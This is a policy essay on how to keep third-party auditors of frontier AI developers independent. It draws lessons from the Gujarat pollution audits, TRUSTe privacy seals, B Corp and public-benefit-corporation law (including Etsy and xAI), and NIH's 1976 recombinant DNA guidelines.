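Illinois developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as the accord's signatories will. A developer in Connecticut could compare five IVOs and pick the one it expected to be easiest to satisfy. If only one were lenient, it could attract most of the business, and the others would have to relax their standards or lose clients. The state could take away the lenient IVO's licence, but only after noticing that its certificates were unreliable, which might take years for dangers that seldom cause visible accidents.

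Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan's experiment in Gujarat is the best available test of this worry. Under the old system, auditors' pollution readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was about 59%. Once the researchers chose, paid and checked the auditors, the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most.

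Some auditing firms worked for plants in both groups in the experiment. They reported far more truthfully for the plants whose audits the researchers had arranged than for the plants that hired them directly. This is strong evidence that the firms knew how to measure pollution and that their incentives had been the problem, so training and qualifications alone would not have helped.

These changes are harder to apply to AI. An engineer can return to a chimney a few weeks later and take the same reading. A second team could rerun an automated test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, provided the developer had kept that version of the model, but it could not so easily repeat an auditor's judgement that managers take warnings seriously. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder still, because nobody yet has a reliable answer to compare their judgements with. This is a good reason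 to favour Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that auditors automate their tests and make them reproducible wherever possible.

Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. With only five IVOs, some might lack the staff to audit a large developer or have worked for one of its rivals. But Connecticut will know who its licensed IVOs are, so it could assign one to each applicant at random, or at least let a developer reject no more than one. Developers might then decide not to apply, though this is less likely the more the certificate helps them in court.

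A central pool would be easier to arrange and would not need a law. If each of the accord's six signatories paid $20 million a year, the pool would receive $120 million annually. By comparison, METR, one of the best-known evaluators, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. Anthropic earned $20 million roughly every four hours in the second quarter of 2026. The companies have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards and could discuss a pool there, though none is known to have proposed one.

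Auditors can lose access as well as money. With $71 million in commitments, METR can probably do without fees from developers, but it can't examine unreleased models without their permission. OpenAI and Anthropic decide whom to admit and could decline to renew an arrangement after an embarrassing report. In Gujarat, auditors had access to the plants because the state required audits. A pool for AI auditors would therefore need to come with a right of access that developers couldn't withdraw over findings they disliked.

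The assessors have made some progress without such a right. On 14 October METR published proposals asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish in a timely way and be open about redactions. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Less than two weeks earlier it had wanted strict editorial control, according to people who spoke to Reuters. METR's reputation probably helped, since Anthropic would have found it hard to get the same credit by using an unknown evaluator. A new evaluator with no reputation has much less bargaining power. The two companies' public promises and press coverage of the talks may have mattered more than METR's reputation.

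### Insurers and an auditor of auditors

Under the mandatory insurance that the AI Frontiers essay on referees proposes, the insurer, rather than the developer, could choose and pay the auditor, and could raise the premium if the report was unfavorable. The insurer would want an accurate report because it would pay more claims than it expected if the auditor was too lenient, and would lose the developer to a cheaper insurer if the auditor was too harsh.

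Auditing by insurers works best for losses that an insurer can afford. For example, a policy might pay at most $2 billion and cover a developer that each year has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $200 billion. The insurer's expected annual loss is $10 million from the smaller accident but only $2 million from the disaster, because it never pays more than the policy's limit. For society, the disaster's expected cost is $200 million a year, twenty times that of the smaller accident. The insurer would therefore have reason to spend most of its auditing budget on the less important danger.

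A much higher limit would narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and insurers are already pulling back from covering AI. A law requiring insurance that nobody would sell would amount to a ban on development. A government might want a ban for some models, but it should choose one openly. For ordinary failures, such as a customer-service agent that gives bad advice, compulsory insurance looks much more promising than letting the developer hire its own certifier.

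Brundage and colleagues also propose regulating the auditors directly. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers, and to wait for a set period before moving from an auditing firm to a developer or back. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor. A nonprofit would oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. American listed companies still pay their own auditors, so this approach relies on auditors fearing the inspector as well as the client.

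The chief executive of Schellman, which audits companies against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, also wants rules for auditors, with minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise under the accord with assessments of very different rigour. Desai argues that people should be sceptical when a firm approves controls it helped to design. Desai also wants reports to state what the assessors left out, so that customers are less likely to mistake a narrow assessment for approval of the whole product.

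Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would gain if the rules required it. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another auditing firm, makes a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market would protect the public and also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The argument is commercial but correct, because buyers who cannot tell a thorough audit from a quick one will usually choose the quick one for its lower price.

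Qualifications that suit established firms might shut out the people who understand the models best. A rule requiring every assessor to hold an accounting-style accreditation would favour Schellman and A-LIGN over METR or Apollo, whose researchers know how to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model but may have no such credential. Desai accepts that both kinds of expertise are necessary. A government could require each audit team to include both, and ask people who sell neither service to draft the qualifications.

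## Privacy seals for early internet companies

Nobody knows yet whether lenient AI auditors will drive out careful ones, but websites in the late 1990s had a similar choice of certifiers. Many sites belonged to young, little-known companies that asked visitors for names, addresses and credit card numbers. American law put few limits on what they did with this information. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, surveyed commercial sites and found that 92% collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about how they handled it.

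The FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999) describes TRUSTe, a nonprofit that opened on 10 June 1997, as the first online privacy seal programme. The organisations behind it were the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and the industry consortium CommerceNet. Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy?* (2011) says the founders wanted websites to disclose their privacy policies so that people could learn how companies used their information.

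TRUSTe originally planned three icons, for good, acceptable and bad privacy policies. No site wanted to display the bad one, according to Slashdot's *TRUSTe Decides Its Own Fate Today*, and TRUSTe settled on a single badge for every member.

### What a website had to do

The licence agreement that TRUSTe (2000) used required a website to

- sign a self-assessment of its privacy practices
- write a privacy statement that TRUSTe approved, covering what information the site collected, how it used and protected it, and who else received it
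- let users opt out before it used or shared their information for unrelated purposes
- pay an annual fee based on its revenue, and reapply every year.

Most of these requirements concerned disclosure. A site could sell its customers' addresses as long as it said so and let them opt out.

TRUSTe could check on its members by planting traceable entries in a site's database to see whether the site honoured removal requests, and by sending in an auditing firm if it suspected a violation. A site that broke the rules had 20 business days to correct the problem, and a majority of TRUSTe's board could still block its expulsion.

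Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008), a critical review of privacy seals, puts the annual fee at $500 to $25,000. A TRUSTe fact sheet (2007) lists 2,490 participating sites and $4.4 million in revenue from seals. That is about $1,800 a site, which would not pay for much inspection. In July 2008 TRUSTe moved all its assets into a new for-profit company.

### How a seal attracts the wrong sites

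A seal that is easy to get is especially prone to adverse selection. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 unfamiliar websites are honest and the other 100 spam anyone who gives them an email address. Visitors cannot tell which are which. A certifier offers a seal for $1,000 a year to any site that fills in a form about its own practices.

Visitors assume that the certifier has checked the site, so the seal brings any site more business. A spammer gains more from looking trustworthy than an honest site does, because it has few satisfied customers to return and recommend it and depends on strangers. In the earlier inequality, V − O is larger for the spammer, while c is $1,000 for both because a spammer can fill in the form as easily as anyone else. A larger proportion of spammers than of honest sites will therefore apply.

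Suppose there are 900 honest sites and 100 spammers, and 10% of the honest sites and 20% of the spammers buy the seal. Then 90 honest sites and 20 spammers display it. About 18% of the sites with the seal are spammers, compared with 9% of those without it, so a visitor who chooses a site with the seal is about twice as likely to get spam as one who chooses a site without it.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the general condition from Bayes' rule. Let t mean that a site is trustworthy and s that it has a seal. The probability that a site with a seal is trustworthy is

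P(t | s) = P(s | t) P(t) / [P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t)]

This is higher than P(t), the probability that any given site is trustworthy, only if P(s | t) > P(s | not t), meaning that trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have the seal. In the example, 10% of trustworthy sites and 20% of untrustworthy ones have it, so the seal should make a visitor more suspicious.

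A strict check can reverse this by raising c only for the spammer, which would have to give up its income from spam to pass. An honest site would still pay little more than the fee.

Edelman suggests two reasons why sites may keep buying a worthless seal, even though visitors should eventually learn to ignore it. Some visitors never learn, and others learn slowly, so the good reputation of a seal's early members benefits the worse sites that join later. If slow learning is the reason, the average quality of a seal's members should fall over time.

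### Edelman's test of two seals

Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, examined about half a million of the web's most popular sites. He used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address into each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman then matched the ratings with the certifiers' published member lists.

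He compared TRUSTe with BBBOnline, which belonged to the Council of Better Business Bureaus, an American organisation that deals with complaints about companies. BBBOnline evaluated applicants in more detail. It required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy, by SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
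|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal still predicted a worse rating after Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. He found the same when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. This check was important because such sites can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways and their owners may be more likely to want a seal.

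BBBOnline's result is less certain. If its members had been no better than other sites, about seven would have failed, and chance alone would produce three or fewer failures roughly 7% of the time. Edelman's estimate of BBBOnline's advantage over uncertified sites is not statistically significant. But the gap between BBBOnline and TRUSTe is much larger and unlikely to be chance, so BBBOnline seems to have avoided TRUSTe's problem.

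None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 were bad sites, but the proportion rose to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Slow learning predicts this rise, but Edelman had to apply recent ratings to earlier years, so a site that behaved well in 1998 and badly later would count as bad throughout. And with only 61 members, a clean record in 1998 is not very surprising.

TRUSTe disputed the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer in the programme and that a third was on its list by mistake. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

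A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. SiteAdvisor penalised sites for sending a lot of email, which TRUSTe did not restrict. An address that Edelman gave to one certified site, MaxMoolah, received 485 emails a week, but the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses. Some of the sites that failed were probably following TRUSTe's rules, which partly clears TRUSTe of certifying rule-breakers. But visitors who took the seal as a sign of good behaviour were still mistaken, and people could easily misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way.

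### What the study cannot show about cause

Edelman compared sites with and without seals but did not follow them before and after certification. His results fit adverse selection, but seals could also have made their holders behave worse, perhaps because customers became less careful. Or businesses that depend on collecting email addresses may be more likely both to buy a seal and to send too much mail. His controls for traffic and type of site make this last explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

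The same applies to BBBOnline. Its checks may have improved its members' practices or kept bad sites out, or companies that join a local business bureau may be more careful to begin with.

The study does not establish why seals are associated with bad behaviour. This matters to a government that hopes seals will make companies behave better, but not to a visitor deciding whether to trust a site, because the seal is a bad sign whatever the reason.

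There is separate evidence that TRUSTe was lenient. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not concluded that any of them required a member to change its practices. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later sued Gratis for selling the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

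TRUSTe's members paid for their own certification, as AI developers do. In its licence agreement, TRUSTe promised a refund to any applicant it rejected. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* points out that a certifier in this position earns money only when it approves an applicant.

### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

In November 2014 TRUSTe agreed to settle FTC charges that it had deceived consumers by claiming to recertify every company with its seal each year. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), TRUSTe skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. If it had about 2,400 members throughout that period, it missed roughly 6% of the reviews. The reviews were TRUSTe's chance to notice that a site had changed owners or started using its customers' data in new ways.

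The other charge concerned TRUSTe's nonprofit status. While TRUSTe was a nonprofit, it required members to include a sentence in their privacy policies describing it as one. When it became a for-profit company in July 2008, it told members about the change, but it then recertified some that had not updated the sentence. A few were still calling TRUSTe a nonprofit in the autumn of 2013. TRUSTe was supposed to be reading these policies, so it either missed a false statement about itself or saw it and allowed it.

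The settlement barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its status or how and when it certified companies. TRUSTe also had to pay $200,000, give the FTC more information each year about its seal for children's websites, and keep detailed records of that programme for ten years. The FTC (2015) approved the final order in March.

The payment was less than $200 for each missed review, while even the smallest members paid $500 a year in 2008. Skipping reviews may therefore have been profitable, before counting legal costs and the damage to TRUSTe's reputation. The threat of further penalties was more serious, because the FTC said each violation of the order could cost up to $16,000.

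The FTC could act against TRUSTe because American law forbids deceptive business practices and TRUSTe had advertised yearly reviews of its members, even though no law required them. *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny* (2014) argued that companies that claim to hold others accountable should meet an equally high standard. The FTC could presumably also act against an AI certifier that skipped the quarterly tests it had promised.

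A public authority therefore policed the private certifier, but only partly. The case addressed whether TRUSTe kept its promises, not whether its standards protected anyone, so a certifier that promised less would have faced less legal risk. The earliest lapses were also about eight years old when the FTC announced the settlement.

### Did seals get companies to publish privacy policies?

TRUSTe's defenders can point out that its founders mainly wanted companies to disclose what they did with personal information, and that companies soon did so. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) compares three years of surveys.

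| Sites with at least one privacy disclosure | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of commercial sites | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Busiest sites | 71% | 93% | 100% |

The random samples exaggerate the increase in disclosure because the FTC drew its 1998 sample from a general business register, while the later surveys covered only sites with many visitors. The busiest sites make a fairer comparison, and disclosure clearly increased among them too.

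Seals can explain only part of this increase. In 2000, 8% of the random sample displayed one, so most sites that disclosed something had no seal. Sites also had other reasons to disclose. The FTC had shown Congress a model for a privacy law in case the industry failed to regulate itself, and IBM, Microsoft and Disney had said they would not advertise on sites without fair privacy practices. Seals may have helped indirectly by giving companies an example of what a privacy policy should contain, but the surveys did not measure this.

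Sites with seals did better on the four principles the FTC looked for: telling users about data practices, giving them choices, letting them see or correct their data, and protecting it. Of the 27 sites with seals in the random sample, 52% followed all four at least in part, compared with 20% of all the sites that collected personal information. But almost half the sites with seals failed a test that was easy to pass. For example, a site could get credit for letting users see or correct their data if it let them update an email address.

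The seals may also have delayed privacy legislation. According to Edelman, the companies that founded TRUSTe preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC praised the seal programmes and advised Congress that a general online privacy law was not yet appropriate. A year later it voted 3–2 to ask for such a law, partly because so few sites had joined the programmes, but Congress did not pass one. Galexia reports that the EFF, which had helped to found TRUSTe, came to regard it as a failed experiment.

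### What made a seal informative

BBBOnline's better result suggests that a certifier should investigate applicants itself and set at least one requirement that a dishonest company would find hard to meet, such as a good record with past customers. The FTC's case suggests that the certifier also has to keep checking companies after it grants the seal. None of this evidence isolates the effect of any single feature.

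Stricter seals were less popular. By the spring of 2000, more than 1,200 sites had TRUSTe's seal and over 450 had BBBOnline's. Only 28 had WebTrust's, which required quarterly audits by accountants. WebTrust had appeared three months after TRUSTe, so a late start does not explain the difference. BBBOnline charged about as much as TRUSTe, but its detailed evaluations created a backlog, and it eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants. A young company that wanted to reassure customers quickly had good reason to choose TRUSTe.

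SiteAdvisor avoided adverse selection because it rated sites whether or not they applied, but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased AI model that way.

Edelman suggests that certifiers who wait for companies to apply should have to publish the complaints they receive and should be liable for certificates they issue negligently. TRUSTe, by contrast, told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications at all. Liability would make seals more expensive. It would also lead certifiers to turn away more applicants, which is its main purpose.

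## B Corp certification and company law

B Lab, an American nonprofit founded in 2006, certifies companies as B Corps if they meet its social and environmental standards. Unlike TRUSTe, whose rules covered only what a website did with personal data, B Lab also requires a company to change its governing documents so that directors consider everyone the business affects, including workers and customers, and not only shareholders. By April 2025 B Lab counted almost 10,000 certified companies in 100 countries. Most are small and privately owned.

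### How a company gets the certificate

An applicant must be a for-profit company that has operated for at least a year. It answers an online questionnaire and uploads evidence for each requirement. An outside auditor then checks the answers and lists any failings, which the company must plan to correct. Applicants should expect this to take at least 12 months, according to B Lab's *Process & Requirements*. The certificate lasts five years, with audits after three and five years.

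Companies also pay an annual fee, part of which goes to the auditor. B Lab's *2026 Pricing for Existing B Corps* sets the fee at $2,100 for a company with revenue of up to $5 million, rising to $52,500 for one with revenue approaching $1 billion.

B Lab's own staff used to check applicants' answers. Now B Lab puts each company in touch with an auditor, so applicants apparently don't choose their own. The system resembles Gujarat's reformed pollution audits in this respect, but B Lab, like TRUSTe, still loses a fee whenever it rejects a company.

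### The certificate and the legal form

How a company meets the legal requirement depends on where it was formed and its legal structure. A limited liability company can amend its operating agreement. According to B Lab's *United States*, a Delaware corporation has to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), which now takes a majority vote of its shareholders. Most small companies must meet the requirement before they are certified. According to B Lab's *FR2*, companies with more than $10 million in revenue or more than 50 full-time employees get a grace period after certification.

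People often confuse the certificate with the legal form, partly because many states call their version of the PBC a "benefit corporation".

| | B Corp certificate | Delaware PBC status |
|---|---|---|
| How a company gets it | By passing B Lab's assessment | By putting the required terms in its charter |
| Outside check | An audit | None, unless the company's own charter or bylaws require one |
| Reporting | A public profile | A statement to stockholders at least every two years, which need not be public |
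| How a company gives it up | By letting the certificate lapse | By amending its charter |

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The company sets its own objectives for that benefit, chooses how to measure them and assesses its own success. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are Delaware public benefit corporations, but neither is known to be a certified B Corp.

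### Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012, while it was still a private company. Delaware, where Etsy was incorporated, did not yet have a public benefit corporation (PBC) law, so Etsy could not convert to a PBC there. At least one early investor, Union Square Ventures, approved of the certification. Its *B Corporation* argues that the best long-term steward of a marketplace is a company that creates value for everyone who uses it.

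Delaware passed its public benefit corporation (PBC) law in 2013. According to The Race to the Bottom's *The Curious Case of Etsy*, B Lab gave companies four years from the passage of such a law to become PBCs or risk losing their certification. Etsy went public in April 2015 without having converted.

By then Etsy would have struggled to convert to a public benefit corporation. The change needed the approval of at least 90% of the stock (Posner 2015), so owners of little more than 10% of the shares could have blocked it by not voting. Stockholders who objected could also have used appraisal rights to make the company buy them out at a price a court considered fair. That August Delaware lowered the threshold to two-thirds and removed appraisal rights for most listed shares. This made conversion more realistic, but Etsy still had to win over a large and changing group of investors.

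Those investors had become impatient because the share price had fallen steeply from its 2015 peak. In 2017 the investment firm Black-and-White Capital suggested that Etsy consider selling itself. In May two more firms, TPG and Dragoneer, disclosed stakes of 4.3% and 3.7% and urged it to look at its strategic options. That year Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut 230 jobs, 22% of its workforce, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018).

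The new chief executive, Josh Silverman, had no easy way to keep the certificate. To convert, Etsy would have had to ask shareholders who wanted higher profits to approve a duty to weigh their interests against other people's, and it might well have lost the vote. B Lab could have waived its rule for Etsy, but other certified companies would have seen that the rule was negotiable. Giving up the certificate could hurt Etsy's reputation, as its prospectus had warned in 2015.

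Silverman gave up Etsy's B Corp certification rather than change the company's corporate structure. EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure* quotes him calling conversion a "complicated, and untested process" for public companies. The process was untested, since no listed American company converted until the software company Veeva did in 2021. The activist investors are not known to have asked Etsy to drop the certification, but they probably influenced the decision, because a new chief executive hired to cut costs had little reason to spend months on a shareholder vote about social purpose.

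Converting to a public benefit corporation might not have protected Etsy's employees. The directors could have given more weight to employees' jobs, but the same shareholders would still have elected the directors.

Vital Farms, an American egg company, converted to a PBC in 2017, the year Etsy declined to. Because it was still private, it needed far fewer people to agree. It kept its certificate when it went public in 2020, and B Lab's *FAQ* lists it among the certified companies that have done so. B Lab asked both companies for the same change, but c in the earlier inequality was low for Vital Farms and high for Etsy. A certifier that wants a legal commitment should therefore get it while the company is young. Under B Lab's grace periods, however, larger companies receive the certificate first and have to persuade their shareholders later.

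### Does certification affect growth?

*The Impact of B Lab Certification on Firm Growth* (Parker, Branzei and colleagues, 2019) followed 249 certified companies, mostly private and North American, between 2011 and 2014. Growth slowed in the short term after certification, especially at the smallest and youngest companies. A plausible reason is that certifying takes up managers' time, and small companies have the least to spare.

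In Europe, by contrast, newly certified companies increased their turnover faster than companies that certified a year later, though their employment and total assets did not grow significantly faster. This comparison is sensible because both groups wanted the certificate. However, it assumes that the exact date of certification is more or less random, and a company might well apply when it expects a good year.

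Both findings could be true, because the costs come during certification and soon after, while customers may take years to notice the logo. The early slowdown would matter more to a young AI company, since a rival could overtake it in a few months.

All of this research measured growth, which matters to a company deciding whether to apply. It cannot show whether certification leads companies to treat workers or the environment better. A before-and-after study of conduct would be much more useful to anyone hoping to adapt B Lab's model to AI safety.

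### The standards of 2025

Until recently, a company needed 80 out of 200 points across five areas to be certified, with no minimum in any area, according to Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*. It could pass with 20 points in each of four areas and none in the fifth. The Grocer called this one of the scheme's biggest weaknesses, because a company could do terribly on human rights or climate change if it did well elsewhere.

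In April 2025, after a consultation that began in December 2020, B Lab replaced the points with minimum requirements in seven areas. Pioneers Post reported in *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification of businesses* (2025) that companies can no longer use strong areas to hide weak ones. An AI certifier that adds up scores would create the same problem, because a developer could use excellent privacy controls to make up for having no safeguards against its models helping someone build a weapon.

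Along with criticism, a European Union directive helped make B Lab's voluntary certificate stricter. The directive now requires independent verification of sustainability labels, and without the change B Lab's members would have lost the right to display the logo in a large market. Companies that wanted to use the B Corp certificate when selling in the EU had to certify under the new standards by 27 September 2026. According to A&L Goodbody's *Evolving B Corp Certification*, B Lab says its certificate now qualifies as a valid label under the directive.

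The new standards cover seven areas: governance and purpose, climate, fair work, human rights, diversity and inclusion, environmental stewardship, and government affairs. A frontier developer could probably still satisfy them all without testing whether its models are dangerous.

### xAI's change of status

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to the state's online record, SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023). The company was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, and its stated aim was to have a positive impact on society and the environment.

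Nevada requires more of benefit corporations than Delaware does, including a published annual report. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* says an outsider must assess the company each year. But the state's own description, quoted in Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), mentions only a third party's standard, which a company can apply to itself without an outside assessment.

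xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024 and never delivered the annual reports, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays an investigation by CNBC. Hardly anyone noticed. A year later Musk's own lawyer, Marc Toberoff, still described xAI as a public benefit corporation, as did Fortune (2025) and Fan and Nguyen's law review article. The change was in Nevada's public records all along, but xAI did not announce it and the law did not make it do so.

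Outsiders don't know why xAI gave up its benefit corporation status. It announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month, though there is no evidence that investors asked for the change. Fan and Nguyen describe Musk as the company's only director, so no other board member could have objected.

MediaPost links the change to xAI's environmental record, noting that the company began running dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data centre a month later. Benefit status would probably not have stopped the turbines, because the company was already ignoring its duty to report and the people breathing the fumes could not have sued under its charter. The civil-rights group NAACP challenged the turbines under the Clean Air Act.

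At the OpenAI trial in April 2026, Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and that xAI shared that risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The next month, he said he would dissolve xAI as a separate company and make it part of SpaceX.

### What outsiders can enforce

Brian Israel, Anthropic's former general counsel, was right that the public cannot sue a PBC's board for neglecting its mission. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a PBC's model could still sue the company under ordinary injury law.

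Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty if together they own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. At the offer price of $83, a 2% stake would have cost roughly $30 billion, while $2 million would have bought about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could hold that many as an ordinary investment, and a well-funded campaign group could buy them in order to sue. The group would normally have to buy before the directors made the decision it wanted to challenge, because someone who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the directors acted.

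Winning a lawsuit against directors would be much harder. The law treats a director's decision as proper if it was informed and disinterested, and not so bad that nobody of sound judgement would approve it. Owning stock, even stock worth billions, does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing profit against the mission.

A Delaware court applied this test in July 2026 in a case about MPower Financing, a student lender and PBC that was running out of cash. Greco and Guarnera explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) that a committee of independent directors had approved a rescue by two existing lenders, whose stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, saying the committee should have looked harder for a better price. In an ordinary corporation, directors selling control must seek the highest value reasonably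 available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors have no such duty and dismissed the suit.

If two companies bid for a PBC that develops frontier models, its directors could accept the lower bid because that buyer promised to keep the safety team. They could also accept the higher bid from a buyer who planned to dismiss the team, as long as they had considered the matter properly. The MPower stockholders did not complain about how the committee had balanced the other interests, and the court left open whether it might ever examine more closely how reasonable that balance was.

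Greco and Guarnera, whose law firm advises companies, recommend that PBC boards record in their minutes that they considered all three interests. Directors who have to write this down may think harder about safety. But, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the minutes would mainly show that the company had followed a procedure.

A developer can promise more in its charter than the law requires. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) compares listed PBCs' charters with those of similar ordinary companies. Some of the PBCs' charters contain several terms that reinforce the company's social commitments, some contain none, and most fall in between. Delaware's statute expressly allows a charter to require the company to publish its report or obtain regular third-party certification.

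A funder or certifier could use this option to have an AI developer's charter require an independent safety audit every year. Managers could not then quietly drop the audit, and outsiders could easily see whether it had happened. The $2 million threshold applies to suits over the balancing duty, so a stockholder with a smaller holding might be able to sue over a missed audit. But the company could still remove the requirement with the board's approval and a majority of the votes, unless the charter required a larger share. If the founders held most of the votes, the requirement would last only as long as they supported it.

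## Research funding and safety rules for biotechnology companies

American biologists in the 1970s could not do without money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as easily as Etsy did without B Lab's certificate. NIH, a federal agency, paid for most research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and which scientists then put into a living cell. NIH had no power to regulate laboratories, but in 1976 it attached safety rules to its grants. Almost fifty years later, the US government tried something similar with researchers who buy synthetic DNA.

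Both sets of rules applied only to people who took federal money. The government could influence private companies only through their partners and customers.

### The guidelines of 1976

Biologists themselves feared that altered microbes might escape and cause disease, especially because many experiments used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, a group of them asked colleagues in 1973 to suspend some of this work. More than 140 scientists from thirteen countries endorsed the pause in February 1975 at a conference in Asilomar, California.

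NIH turned the conference's principles into detailed guidelines. The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory up to one with airlocks, special ventilation and protective clothing. They also set levels of biological containment, the use of weakened microbes that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

On 23 June 1976, NIH announced that the guidelines would apply from that day to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and that it expected others to adopt them (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies later agreed to require the researchers they funded to follow the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

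NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to regulations because scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them as evidence came in. NIH could also introduce them quickly. It did not publish a draft of its environmental review, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), until September, and it finished the review sixteen months after the guidelines took effect. The campaign group Friends of the Earth sued, arguing that the research should wait for the review.

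The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency that funded most of the research should not also police it. His objection had merit because NIH wanted the research to succeed and Fredrickson thought it urgent to let it proceed. NIH partly addressed the objection by opening its advisory committee's meetings to the public. It later added members who were not scientists, including a former congressman as chairman.

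### How NIH enforced its rules

Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee to review proposed experiments and check that its laboratories were suitable. From January 1979 the institutions also took over most of the work of interpreting and enforcing the guidelines. NIH could not have inspected every laboratory itself, but under this arrangement committee members judged colleagues who brought in grants. The revised guidelines therefore reserved some seats for people from outside the institution.

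The penalty also gave committees a reason to be strict. If a project broke the rules, NIH could stop funding both that project and other recombinant DNA research at the same institution, so one careless professor could cost colleagues their funding.

The best-known offender was Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980, without his university's approval, he treated two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, by putting recombinant DNA into their bone marrow cells. NIH concluded that he had broken its recombinant DNA guidelines and the federal rules on human experiments. He resigned as head of his division and lost several grants.

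NIH might have withdrawn Cline's grants because of the human experiments alone, so the case is imperfect evidence about the guidelines. It does show that NIH was willing to take funding away from a prominent scientist, while many of the aid agencies Svensson studied were unwilling to do the same to a government. NIH had plenty of other applicants for the money, so withholding it from one of them did the agency very little harm.

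### Companies outside the rules

Genentech, one of the first companies to make drugs with recombinant DNA, began in April 1976, two months before NIH released the guidelines. It raised its money from private investors, so NIH had no grant to withhold.

NIH could only invite such companies to take part. By 1980 the guidelines included a procedure for voluntary compliance. A company could set up its own biosafety committee, register it with NIH and submit experiments for the same review that universities went through, and NIH would protect the company's trade secrets. Many companies did so, although NIH could not fine them or close them down if they broke the rules.

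Young biotechnology companies had several reasons to comply with the NIH guidelines. They depended on universities. Genentech, for example, did some of its first experiments at the University of California, San Francisco, where its co-founder Herbert Boyer was a professor. Laboratories with NIH grants had to follow the guidelines even in experiments that someone else funded, so a company that ignored them could have endangered its partners' grants.

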